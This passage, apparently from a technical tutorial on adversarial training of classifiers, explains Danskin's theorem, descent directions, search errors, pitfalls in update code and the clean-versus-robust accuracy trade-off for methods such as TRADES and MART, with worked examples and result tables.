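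The condition applies to the data after the attack, and clear labels before the attack do not guarantee it. It is an open question which distributions satisfy the condition, apart from special cases. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie in two intervals separated by a gap of at least $2\epsilon$, and 75% of the labels in each interval belong to one class.

For an adversarially consistent loss, the bound also holds with $a = 0$, so it needs no assumption about the labels. For the $\rho$-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a simpler and better version:

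$$R(f)-R^* \;\le\; R_{\varphi_\rho}(f)-R_{\varphi_\rho}^*.$$

An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 then means at most one percentage point of excess error, on any distribution.

#### A unique best classifier

The third exception covers data in which labels can come close to an even split under attack, as long as points with an exactly even split have zero probability. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that if the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent under attack exactly when the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate is essentially unique. "Essentially unique" means that if two classifiers are optimal, so is any classifier that matches both wherever they agree.

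Two equally common classes with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of the same width illustrate the condition. If their means are 2 apart, the best classifier is essentially unique for budgets below 1, and convex losses are consistent. At a budget of 1, the adversary can shift the two distributions onto each other, so that either label is equally likely at every point. Always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ are then both optimal, with a worst-case error rate of 50%. Because these two classifiers disagree everywhere, the best classifier could be essentially unique only if every classifier were optimal. It is not unique, because a classifier that answers $+1$ on the side of the $-1$ mean and $-1$ on the other side does worse.

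The condition can also fail at any budget. One distribution has a unique best ordinary classifier but more than one best robust classifier, however small $\epsilon$ is. It is still unknown in general which well-behaved distributions satisfy the condition.

Frank's bound for this case implies that the error rate converges, but is too loose to be a practical guarantee. For the logistic loss and an excess surrogate loss of 0.01, its first term alone allows 35 percentage points of excess error. A second term depends on how much of the data the attack brings close to an even split. In the Gaussian example, the bound gets worse as the budget approaches half the distance between the means. Some of the looseness comes from a factor of six that Frank attributes to the proof method.

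### Should training switch to a consistent loss?

All these consistency results assume two classes, exact searches, unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. They also don't cover how hard the loss is to minimise. Frank and Niles-Weed expect minimising the worst-case $\rho$-margin loss to be effective at reducing the worst-case error rate, but the shape of this loss makes gradient training difficult. It is flat for every negative margin, so an image that the adversary can push well across the decision boundary contributes no gradient. Early in training, that may be most of the images. Cross-entropy is steepest on those images, which is a good practical reason to keep it for the weight update even though it fails on the coin-toss example.

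## Updating the weights at the perturbed input

Once the search has returned a perturbation, the weight update treats it as a constant and takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the perturbed input. A theorem from the 1960s justifies this under certain conditions, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. However, much of the literature uses an incorrect version of the theorem.

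### Why the perturbation can stay fixed

Write $\ell(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss of one image at $x+\delta$, and $F(\theta) = \max_\delta \ell(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst-case loss. If there is a single maximiser $\delta^*(\theta)$ and it moves smoothly with the weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*) + J^\top\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\delta^*),$$

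where $J$ contains the derivatives of $\delta^*$ with respect to the weights. The last term is zero. If $\delta^*$ lies inside the budget, the input gradient vanishes there. If it lies on the edge, it can only slide along the edge, and the loss has no slope in that direction.

We can check this on the linear model from the earlier unit test, with $w = (2,-1,0.5)$. With a max-norm budget of 0.1 and label $+1$, the perturbed input is $(0.9, 0.6, -1.1)$. Holding this input fixed gives a weight gradient of $(-0.309, -0.206, 0.377)$, and differentiating the closed form for the worst-case loss gives the same numbers.

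### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem does not need the maximiser to be unique or to move smoothly. Mądry and colleagues list its conditions:

1. The set of allowed perturbations is nonempty and compact, which for a budget around an image is always true.
2. For every allowed perturbation, the loss is differentiable in the weights.
3. The weight gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta)$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together.

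The worst-case loss then has a directional derivative, the rate at which it changes for a small step along $h$, in every direction:

$$F'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\delta).$$

$S^*(\theta)$ is the set of maximisers. If there is only one, $F$ is differentiable at $\theta$, and its gradient is the loss's weight gradient at that maximiser.

The common reading leaves out this last condition. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), for example, equates the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at the optimum and does not mention uniqueness. Mądry and colleagues went further, claiming in a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss if that gradient isn't zero.

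### When two perturbations tie

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false, because the step can raise the worst-case loss no matter how small the learning rate is.

When two perturbations tie for the highest loss, a gradient step computed at one of them can raise the maximum loss. Suppose there are two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two possible perturbations, P and Q, with losses $2a+b$ and $-a+b$. Both weights start at zero, so both losses are zero. If the search returns P, the gradient is $(2,1)$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $a=-2\eta$ and $b=-\eta$. The loss at P falls to $-5\eta$, but the loss at Q, now the maximum, rises to $\eta$. Lowering only $b$ by $\eta$ would have reduced both losses to $-\eta$.

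The corollary's proof contains a sign error. Mądry and colleagues calculated the directional derivative along the gradient, found it positive, and concluded that $F$ decreases in the opposite direction. But directional derivatives are one-sided, as Cevher (2023) points out in a *Mathematics of Data* lecture. With $h=(2,1)$, the formula gives $F'(\theta;h)=\max(5,-1)=5$ and $F'(\theta;-h)=\max(-5,1)=1$, so $F$ increases in both directions.

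Cevher, a co-author of Latorre, illustrates the problem with $\max_{|\delta|\le1} x\delta = |x|$. At $x=0$, every $\delta$ is a maximiser, and choosing $\delta=1$ produces a step away from zero. No step could have helped, since zero is the minimum. The example with P and Q is more damaging because a good direction exists and the update does not follow it.

Exact ties between perturbations with different weight gradients are rare, since under the theorem's conditions $F$ is differentiable at almost every setting of the weights. But training tends to approach these ties, because lowering the highest loss stops helping once another perturbation's loss becomes the highest. Near a tie, a step with a normal learning rate can raise the maximum loss, as an infinitesimal step does at the tie itself. For example, starting from $a=0.001$ and $b=0$, a step with learning rate 0.1 raises the maximum from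 0.002 to 0.099.

Mądry and colleagues' PGD restarts ended at similar losses, which suggests that near-ties are common in networks. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, so these were separate peaks. Similar losses do no harm by themselves. A small step against the weight gradient at one perturbation raises the loss at another only if the two weight gradients have a negative inner product, which the restarts don't measure.

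### Danskin's descent direction

Latorre and colleagues' corrected method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), searches for several perturbations of each image and combines their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the calculation. Let $G$ be a matrix whose $M$ columns are weight gradients, each averaged over the batch with one perturbation per image. DDi finds the shortest weighted average of the columns and steps against it:

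$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha\ge0,\;\sum_m\alpha_m=1}\|G\alpha\|_2^2, \qquad \text{direction} = -\frac{G\alpha^*}{\|G\alpha^*\|_2}.$$

For P and Q, the weighted averages are $(3\alpha-1,\,1)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on P. The shortest is $(0,1)$, at $\alpha=1/3$, so DDi lowers only $b$. If the shortest average is zero, as in Cevher's example, no direction lowers the maximum to first order.

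With PGD-10 and ten perturbations per image, DDi takes 110 pairs of forward and backward passes per update instead of 11, and it also has to store ten gradients the size of the network. The direction is still approximate, because a batch of 128 images with ten perturbations each allows $10^{128}$ combinations and $G$ contains only ten of them.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, DDi made networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation robust faster than PGD did in the early stages of training, and was more stable. PGD still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most people train. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this, and Cevher concedes in his lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

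The small example suggests why. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a new search before each step, the usual update steps against P once, then against Q twice. The worst-case loss goes from 0 to 0.1, then to −0.1 and −0.3. With DDi, the loss goes from 0 to −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so the two methods have the same loss after three steps.

This pattern holds generally for losses that are convex in the weights. By a convex version of the theorem, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of $F$, the slope of a plane that touches $F$ at the current weights and never lies above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to any given point with a lower loss, even if the step raises the loss. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses this version to train several cooperating models. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in the weights, but random starts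 give an image a different perturbation in each epoch, so over time the updates may average over the competing peaks much as DDi does within one step.

There is no good case for using DDi on ordinary image classifiers. Results on text also need careful evaluation. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* adapts DDi to text classifiers by searching over token embeddings, and warns that adversarial training can produce badly miscalibrated models whose gradients interfere with common attacks. In some cases, apparent robustness was up to three times too high until the evaluation rescaled the model's scores before attacking.

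### When the search stops short

Even a unique maximiser helps little if the search doesn't find it. Liang and colleagues warn that substantially suboptimal perturbations can distort the weight update, and that people usually stop the search early.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) worked out how large the error can be under two assumptions. One is that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. This also rules out ties. The other is that the weight gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two perturbations. They measure the quality of a perturbation $\hat\delta$ by how much a linear approximation of the loss could still rise within the budget:

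$$c(\hat\delta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,(\delta-\hat\delta)^\top g, \qquad g=\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,\hat\delta).$$

With a max-norm budget, this becomes

$$c(\hat\delta) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \hat\delta^\top g.$$

The measure is zero when every coordinate either has a zero gradient or sits at the edge of its interval that the gradient points towards. At $\hat\delta=0$, it equals the first-order estimate, from the linear case, of the rise in loss. For pixels close to black or white, the valid range shortens the interval, so the code should use each pixel's actual interval instead of $\epsilon$.

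The error in the weight gradient then satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\hat\delta)-\nabla F(\theta)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|\hat\delta-\delta^*\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\sqrt{c(\hat\delta)/\mu}.$$

The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{c}$, so halving the bound requires dividing $c$ by four. The earlier one-dimensional loss, $1+d-1.25d^2$ with a budget of 1, meets the concavity condition with $\mu=2.5$ and has its maximum at $d=0.4$.

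| Search result | $d$ | $c$ | Bound on distance to maximum | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 3.000 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Ten steps of 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Ten steps of 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ten steps of 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither assumption holds for ReLU networks. As long as no ReLU switches, the scores are linear in the perturbation, and cross-entropy of linear scores is convex. The loss then curves upward or not at all, whereas one assumption requires it to curve downward. When a ReLU switches, the weight gradient can jump, so no constant $L$ exists. These jumps also violate the third condition of Danskin's theorem.

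The loss is convex within each region where no ReLU switches, so an isolated peak in the interior of the budget can only lie where one does, which is also where the gradient can jump. Mądry and colleagues argue that these jumps don't matter because they occur on a set of measure zero, which training will never hit. That argument would be convincing if the inputs were random, but training uses inputs found by searching for the maximum.

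Without strong concavity, a search can come very close to the highest loss and still return the wrong gradient. At $a=-0.001$ and $b=0$, Q has the higher loss, so a search that returns P misses the maximum by only 0.003, but the two gradients differ by 3 in the first weight. This error matters less if the loss is convex in the weights, because the bound from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, described with the search methods, then depends on the shortfall in loss and not on the error in the gradient.

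Logging $c$ for a network still takes little extra compute, because the search already computes $g$. A high value means that the search stopped too early, while a low value means only that no small move would raise the loss much. For example, if every ReLU in some layer of a network without skip connections is off, the input gradient is zero and so is $c$, even if a much worse perturbation exists elsewhere.

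Mądry and colleagues make a more limited case for inexact searches by applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations, in which the one PGD found is the true maximum. If that maximum is unique, the update lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but it may not lower the loss at perturbations outside the smaller set. The theorem also assumes that the search and the update use the same loss, so it doesn't cover BETA, which uses a different loss for each.

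In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD's search for the worst-case perturbation converges in two-layer networks if it maximises a reflected loss, $-\varphi(-m)$ instead of $\varphi(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. For the logistic loss, the reflected loss is concave in the margin, and its slope does not approach zero when the model is confident. Their guarantee for the full training process also requires linearly separable data.

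### What happens in practice

Training works far better than the theory suggests. In Mądry and colleagues' runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss at the perturbed training images fell steadily, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 each time they cut the learning rate. Smaller steps would reduce zigzagging between tied perturbations, but they also reduce ordinary gradient noise, so either effect could have caused the drops. The curves also don't show whether single updates raised the true worst-case loss, because they record only the loss at the perturbations PGD found.

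Some small networks that could learn the task from clean images ended up predicting the same class for every input when trained against PGD. With ten equally common classes, the usual sign of this is a loss that stays near 2.30.

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger and more variable weight gradients than ordinary training, and that this slows gradient descent with momentum. Its remedy, ENGM, regulates how much each image contributes to the batch gradient.

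A perturbation also goes out of date as the weights change. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied training in which the adversary and the model take turns, each finding its best response to the other's last move. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple setting where a unique and robust equilibrium exists. In the example with P and Q, taking five steps against P at a learning rate of 0.1, without a new search, raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.5.

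### Checking the update code

Mistakes in this part of the code rarely cause a crash, so they are worth testing for. The following version of the update includes a check that the search and the update see the same network:

```
freeze batch-norm running averages; switch dropout off
delta = search(x, y)       # gradients with respect to delta only
detach delta
L_search = loss at x + delta          # occasionally, as a check

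switch to the mode used for the weight update
clear all weight gradients
L_update = loss at x + delta
log L_search - L_update
backward pass on L_update; update the weights
search again before the next update
```

In training mode, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so perturbing one image changes the scores of the others. Each search step also shifts the running averages unless the code freezes them. If the search runs in evaluation mode, it uses the running averages while the update uses batch statistics, so the perturbation is the worst case for a slightly different network. If the logged loss is much higher at the end of the search than at the update, the perturbations are losing strength between the two, and the other mode is worth trying. Robust accuracy in evaluation mode is the right basis for comparing the two modes, since that is how the model will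 run.

Dropout switches off a new random set of units in every pass, so if it stays on during the search, each step climbs a different loss surface.

If the perturbation isn't detached before the weight update, automatic differentiation may also differentiate through the search that produced it, since that search depends on the weights. When the search finds an exact maximum that moves smoothly with the weights, the extra gradient term is zero and computing it only wastes memory. When the search is inexact, the term can be harmful, because the update can lower the loss by steering the search towards harmless points, which trains the model for gradient masking. The mistake has no effect with sign steps, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, but it can with Euclidean steps.

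In many frameworks, a backward pass adds to the stored weight gradients instead of replacing them. If the search runs full backward passes and the code doesn't clear the stored gradients before the update, the update includes the gradients from every search step. The linear model can be used to detect this error. After one FGSM step, the correct weight gradient is $(-0.309, -0.206, 0.377)$, but code that doesn't clear the stored gradients returns $(-0.578, -0.340, 0.646)$. For a network, one can save the perturbed batch, recompute its weight gradient from scratch in the same mode and with the same random numbers, and compare it with the gradient that the training loop used.

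## Balancing clean accuracy against robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than networks trained without an adversary. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared, the average difference was 7.59 points. The loss function and the training budget can shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but researchers disagree about why clean accuracy falls, and therefore about how much of the drop is avoidable.

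### A task where the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-class task that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, here 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

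With 900 weak features and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$. Zero is then three standard deviations from the mean, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An adversary with a max-norm budget of 0.2 can subtract $0.2y$ from every weak feature. Their average then has mean $-0.1y$, and its accuracy drops to 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

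Adding a multiple of the strong feature to the average of the weak ones gives classifiers between these extremes:

| Weight on the strong feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.10 | 97.5% | 26.1% |
| 0.15 | 95.3% | 68.9% |
| 0.20 | 95.0% | 91.6% |
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier, linear or not. If the clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

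$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. When the adversary shifts the weak features of an input with label $+1$ and a correct strong feature to a mean of $-0.1$, the input looks exactly like a clean input with label $-1$ and a wrong strong feature. A classifier that labels the first correctly must therefore mislabel the second. Inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a wrong one, so each point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact distribution.

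The conflict between clean accuracy and robustness depends on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.05, the average of the weak features still has 93.3% accuracy under attack, and below about 0.045 it is more robust than the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave these pixels no weight. They also used ordinary training on only the pixels fairly strongly related to the label, and the resulting classifier was robust. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

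### Too few training examples

People classify slightly perturbed photographs correctly, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) starts from this observation and attributes the loss of clean accuracy to limited data.

Their simplest example is a linear regression with three uncorrelated features. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training example has input $(0,0,1)$. Many weight vectors fit it, and the one with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0,0,1)$. Adding an example with input $(1,1,0)$ and the correct target, 1, changes the smallest-norm solution to $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, which makes the first weight more accurate but the second less accurate. If the second feature has a mean square of 10 and the first a mean square of 1, the expected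 squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A correct example can make predictions worse here because two examples do not determine three weights. This harm disappears once the examples span every direction.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only when there were more. Both findings fit an analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues describe. When perturbations are small, the difference first grows with the amount of data and then vanishes. When they are large enough to change the correct answer, the difference remains even with unlimited data.

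If data are the bottleneck, unlabelled images should help. Robust self-training uses them in two steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and let it label the others.
2. Train a new network on all the images, with both a clean and an adversarial loss.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 500,000 extra images. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step gradient attack.

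| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

When PGD training and ordinary training both used the extra images, the loss of clean accuracy from PGD training fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. This is good evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the loss, but it doesn't show whether enough data would eliminate the remaining 4.6 points.

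### Training methods that miss a good classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm. The usual budget $\epsilon$ is 0.031, so the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, which meets the condition given earlier for a perfectly robust classifier to exist.

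Yang and colleagues constructed a classifier for any number of classes that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attacked image is at most $\epsilon$ from its own class and at least $0.212 - \epsilon$ from every other, so the classification stays correct for any $\epsilon$ below 0.106. The classifier's scores also change slowly with the input. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification. They point out that the task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation between classes, because the normal distributions of its two classes overlap.

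The construction assumes that the classifier knows every possible member of each class, but a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to some dog than to any cat in the training set. The maximum norm also makes separation easy, since it counts only the largest of 3,072 differences, and almost any two photographs differ by 0.2 in at least one of them. The measurement shows that a robust and accurate classifier could exist for these images, but not that anyone could find it from 50,000 examples.

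Their training experiments support the same conclusion. A network trained with PGD correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images and 93.45% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network was thus accurate and robust on the training set but failed to generalise.

Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES and PGD training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under the PGD-10 attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved both accuracies for TRADES, but for PGD training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Better generalisation methods can therefore recover some of the lost clean accuracy, though on CIFAR-10 all the robust models stayed more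 than seven points below the ordinary network's 93.81%.

### Perturbations that change the correct answer

An adversary with a large enough budget can change an image so much that it belongs to another class. A network trained to keep its original answer then misclassifies the changed image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens on MNIST at commonly used budgets.

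Researchers altered 100 test digits, each within the perturbation budget, to resemble digits from other classes. An alteration counted as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, an automated procedure succeeded for 21% of the digits and a manual one for 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

One model was certified to stay correct on 87% of test digits under any change within a budget of 0.4. The model agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered manually. The certificate was valid, but it was based on the assumption that the original label stays correct for every change within the budget.

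The problem is milder on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people the attacked images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so a person would reach only about 90% robust accuracy.

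This limits robust accuracy, but it explains the loss of clean accuracy less well. To misclassify a clean test image for this reason, the network would have to carry over the label of a nearby training image from another class. In CIFAR-10, no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image from another class. Any effect on clean accuracy would therefore have to be indirect. For example, fitting wrongly labelled perturbations might distort features the network uses elsewhere.

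### Telling the explanations apart

All these causes can operate at once, but they predict different results in experiments that researchers could run:

- **More data at a fixed budget.** Train ordinary and adversarial networks of the same design on ever larger sets of real, correctly labelled images. If limited data are to blame, the difference in clean accuracy should approach zero. If the conflict lies in the task, as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, it should level off above zero.
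- **Better training on the same data.** If current methods are to blame, some new method should match the clean accuracy of ordinary training on the same images without losing robustness.
- **Only perturbations that keep the label.** Have people check the perturbed images and remove those whose label has changed, in training as well as in testing. If clean accuracy recovers, those images caused the loss.

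The self-training results come closest to the first experiment, although an ordinary classifier supplied the extra labels. They suggest that limited data is a large part of the explanation for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues measured generalisation gaps that fit this explanation as well as theirs, since either more data or better methods could close them.

### From two kinds of error to TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built TRADES on the same split of the robust error as in the linear case:

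$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The boundary error counts the inputs that the model gets right only without an attack, so it equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split between clean error and boundary error with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose label changes every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no clean error but a boundary error of 100%, since every input is within $\epsilon$ of the other class. A classifier that always answers $+1$ has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error.

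TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss. With two classes and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, the derivation has three steps:

1. Choose a surrogate $\varphi$ that never increases with the margin, never goes below zero and is at least 1 at a margin of zero. The clean error is then at most the average of $\varphi(f(x)\,y)$.
2. An input can add to the boundary error only if the score at some allowed $x'$ has the opposite sign from $f(x)$ or is zero. Then $f(x)f(x') \le 0$, and dividing by a positive number $\lambda$ doesn't change that. The boundary error is thus at most the average of $\max_{x'} \varphi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$.
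3. The sum of the two averages is an upper bound on the robust error.

The label appears only in the clean term. The other term compares the model's prediction at $x'$ with its prediction at $x$, so it can also use unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues prove a tighter version of the bound and show that no tighter bound holds for all distributions.

With more than two classes, cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) replace the two surrogates:

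$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ replaces $1/\lambda$. This step is a heuristic, and the bound no longer holds. As an earlier example showed, a perturbation can change the prediction while causing only a small divergence, so $\beta$ has to be large for such changes to add much to the loss.

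The weight $\beta$ determines which of two models has the lower loss. Suppose that on a two-class image, model A gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, which the adversary can lower to 0.4, and model B gives it 0.6, which the adversary can lower to 0.55. Only B is robust. The divergence is 0.382 for A and 0.005 for B.

| | Clean term | Loss at $\beta=0.5$ | Loss at $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
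| Model A | 0.223 | 0.414 | 2.515 |
| Model B | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.542 |

The losses are equal at a $\beta$ of about 0.76. Above that, training favours the less confident but robust model.

### What each point of clean accuracy buys

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and a budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost, relative to the row above.

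| $\beta$ | Clean | Robust | Boundary error | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 | |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 | 0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend values of $\beta$ between 1 and 10 and say that the method is not very sensitive to the choice. For this network, the choice matters more than they suggest. Giving up the first few points of clean accuracy improves robustness a lot, but beyond $\beta = 3$ each further point lost adds less than a point of robust accuracy.

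A larger network gains more robustness from a high $\beta$. For a 34-layer wide network, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%, or about two points of robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

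Twenty-step PGD may overestimate the robust accuracy of some of these models. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines this problem, so anyone choosing $\beta$ should measure robust accuracy with a stronger attack.

### MART and mixed losses

MART concentrates the penalty on images that the model classifies badly. Its loss at the perturbed input $x' = x+\hat\delta$ is

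$$L_{\text{MART}} = -\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial cross-entropy, and the second penalizes the probability of the most likely wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ gives the divergence little weight where the clean prediction is confident and correct. The factor is 0.05 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and 0.8 when that probability is 0.2. Unlike TRADES, MART has no separate loss on the clean image, which may be why its clean accuracy tends to be lower.

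A plain mixture averages the clean and adversarial losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y) + \alpha\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta),y).$$

Training on a mix of clean and adversarial loss, with a share $\alpha$ given to the adversarial loss, is easy to implement, but the gradients of the two losses can point in opposite directions. This happens in the task of Tsipras and colleagues when a linear model with logistic loss has weights close to zero on the weak features. The clean loss pushes each of these weights up in proportion to the feature's mean, 0.1. At a budget of 0.2, the adversarial loss pushes it down in proportion to $0.1-0.2=-0.1$. With equal shares, the two effects cancel or the adversarial one is slightly stronger, so the weak features get no weight. Any $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more therefore gives the same kind of solution as fully adversarial training, and only smaller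 values trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues compared a mixture of this kind with TRADES on CIFAR-10, both without extra images. As the weight on the adversarial loss rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2 times that on the clean loss, the mixture's clean accuracy fell from 85.11% to 83.87% and its robust accuracy rose from 39.58% to 41.75%. TRADES with $\beta = 3$ beat all three mixtures on both measures, with 85.55% clean and 46.63% robust accuracy. Penalising changes in the prediction, as TRADES does, appears to be the better way to include the clean image, although the attack was only ten-step PGD. Tsipras and colleagues also report that adding clean images to the adversarial batches did not prevent the loss of clean accuracy.

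### The 2020 comparison

Gowal and colleagues trained the same 28-layer network with each loss, used early stopping throughout and tested the models with a strong set of attacks. They also tried the simplest control, which is to train with a larger budget than the one used at test time. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent at a test budget of 8/255, with the boundary error calculated from the two accuracies.

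| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.85 | 50.80 | 15.15 | 34.05 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 17.26 | 30.83 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 19.49 | 28.58 |
| Standard, trained at 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 17.87 | 30.48 |
| Standard, trained at 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 16.40 | 31.79 |

The boundary errors are lower estimates, since the attacks may have missed some errors.

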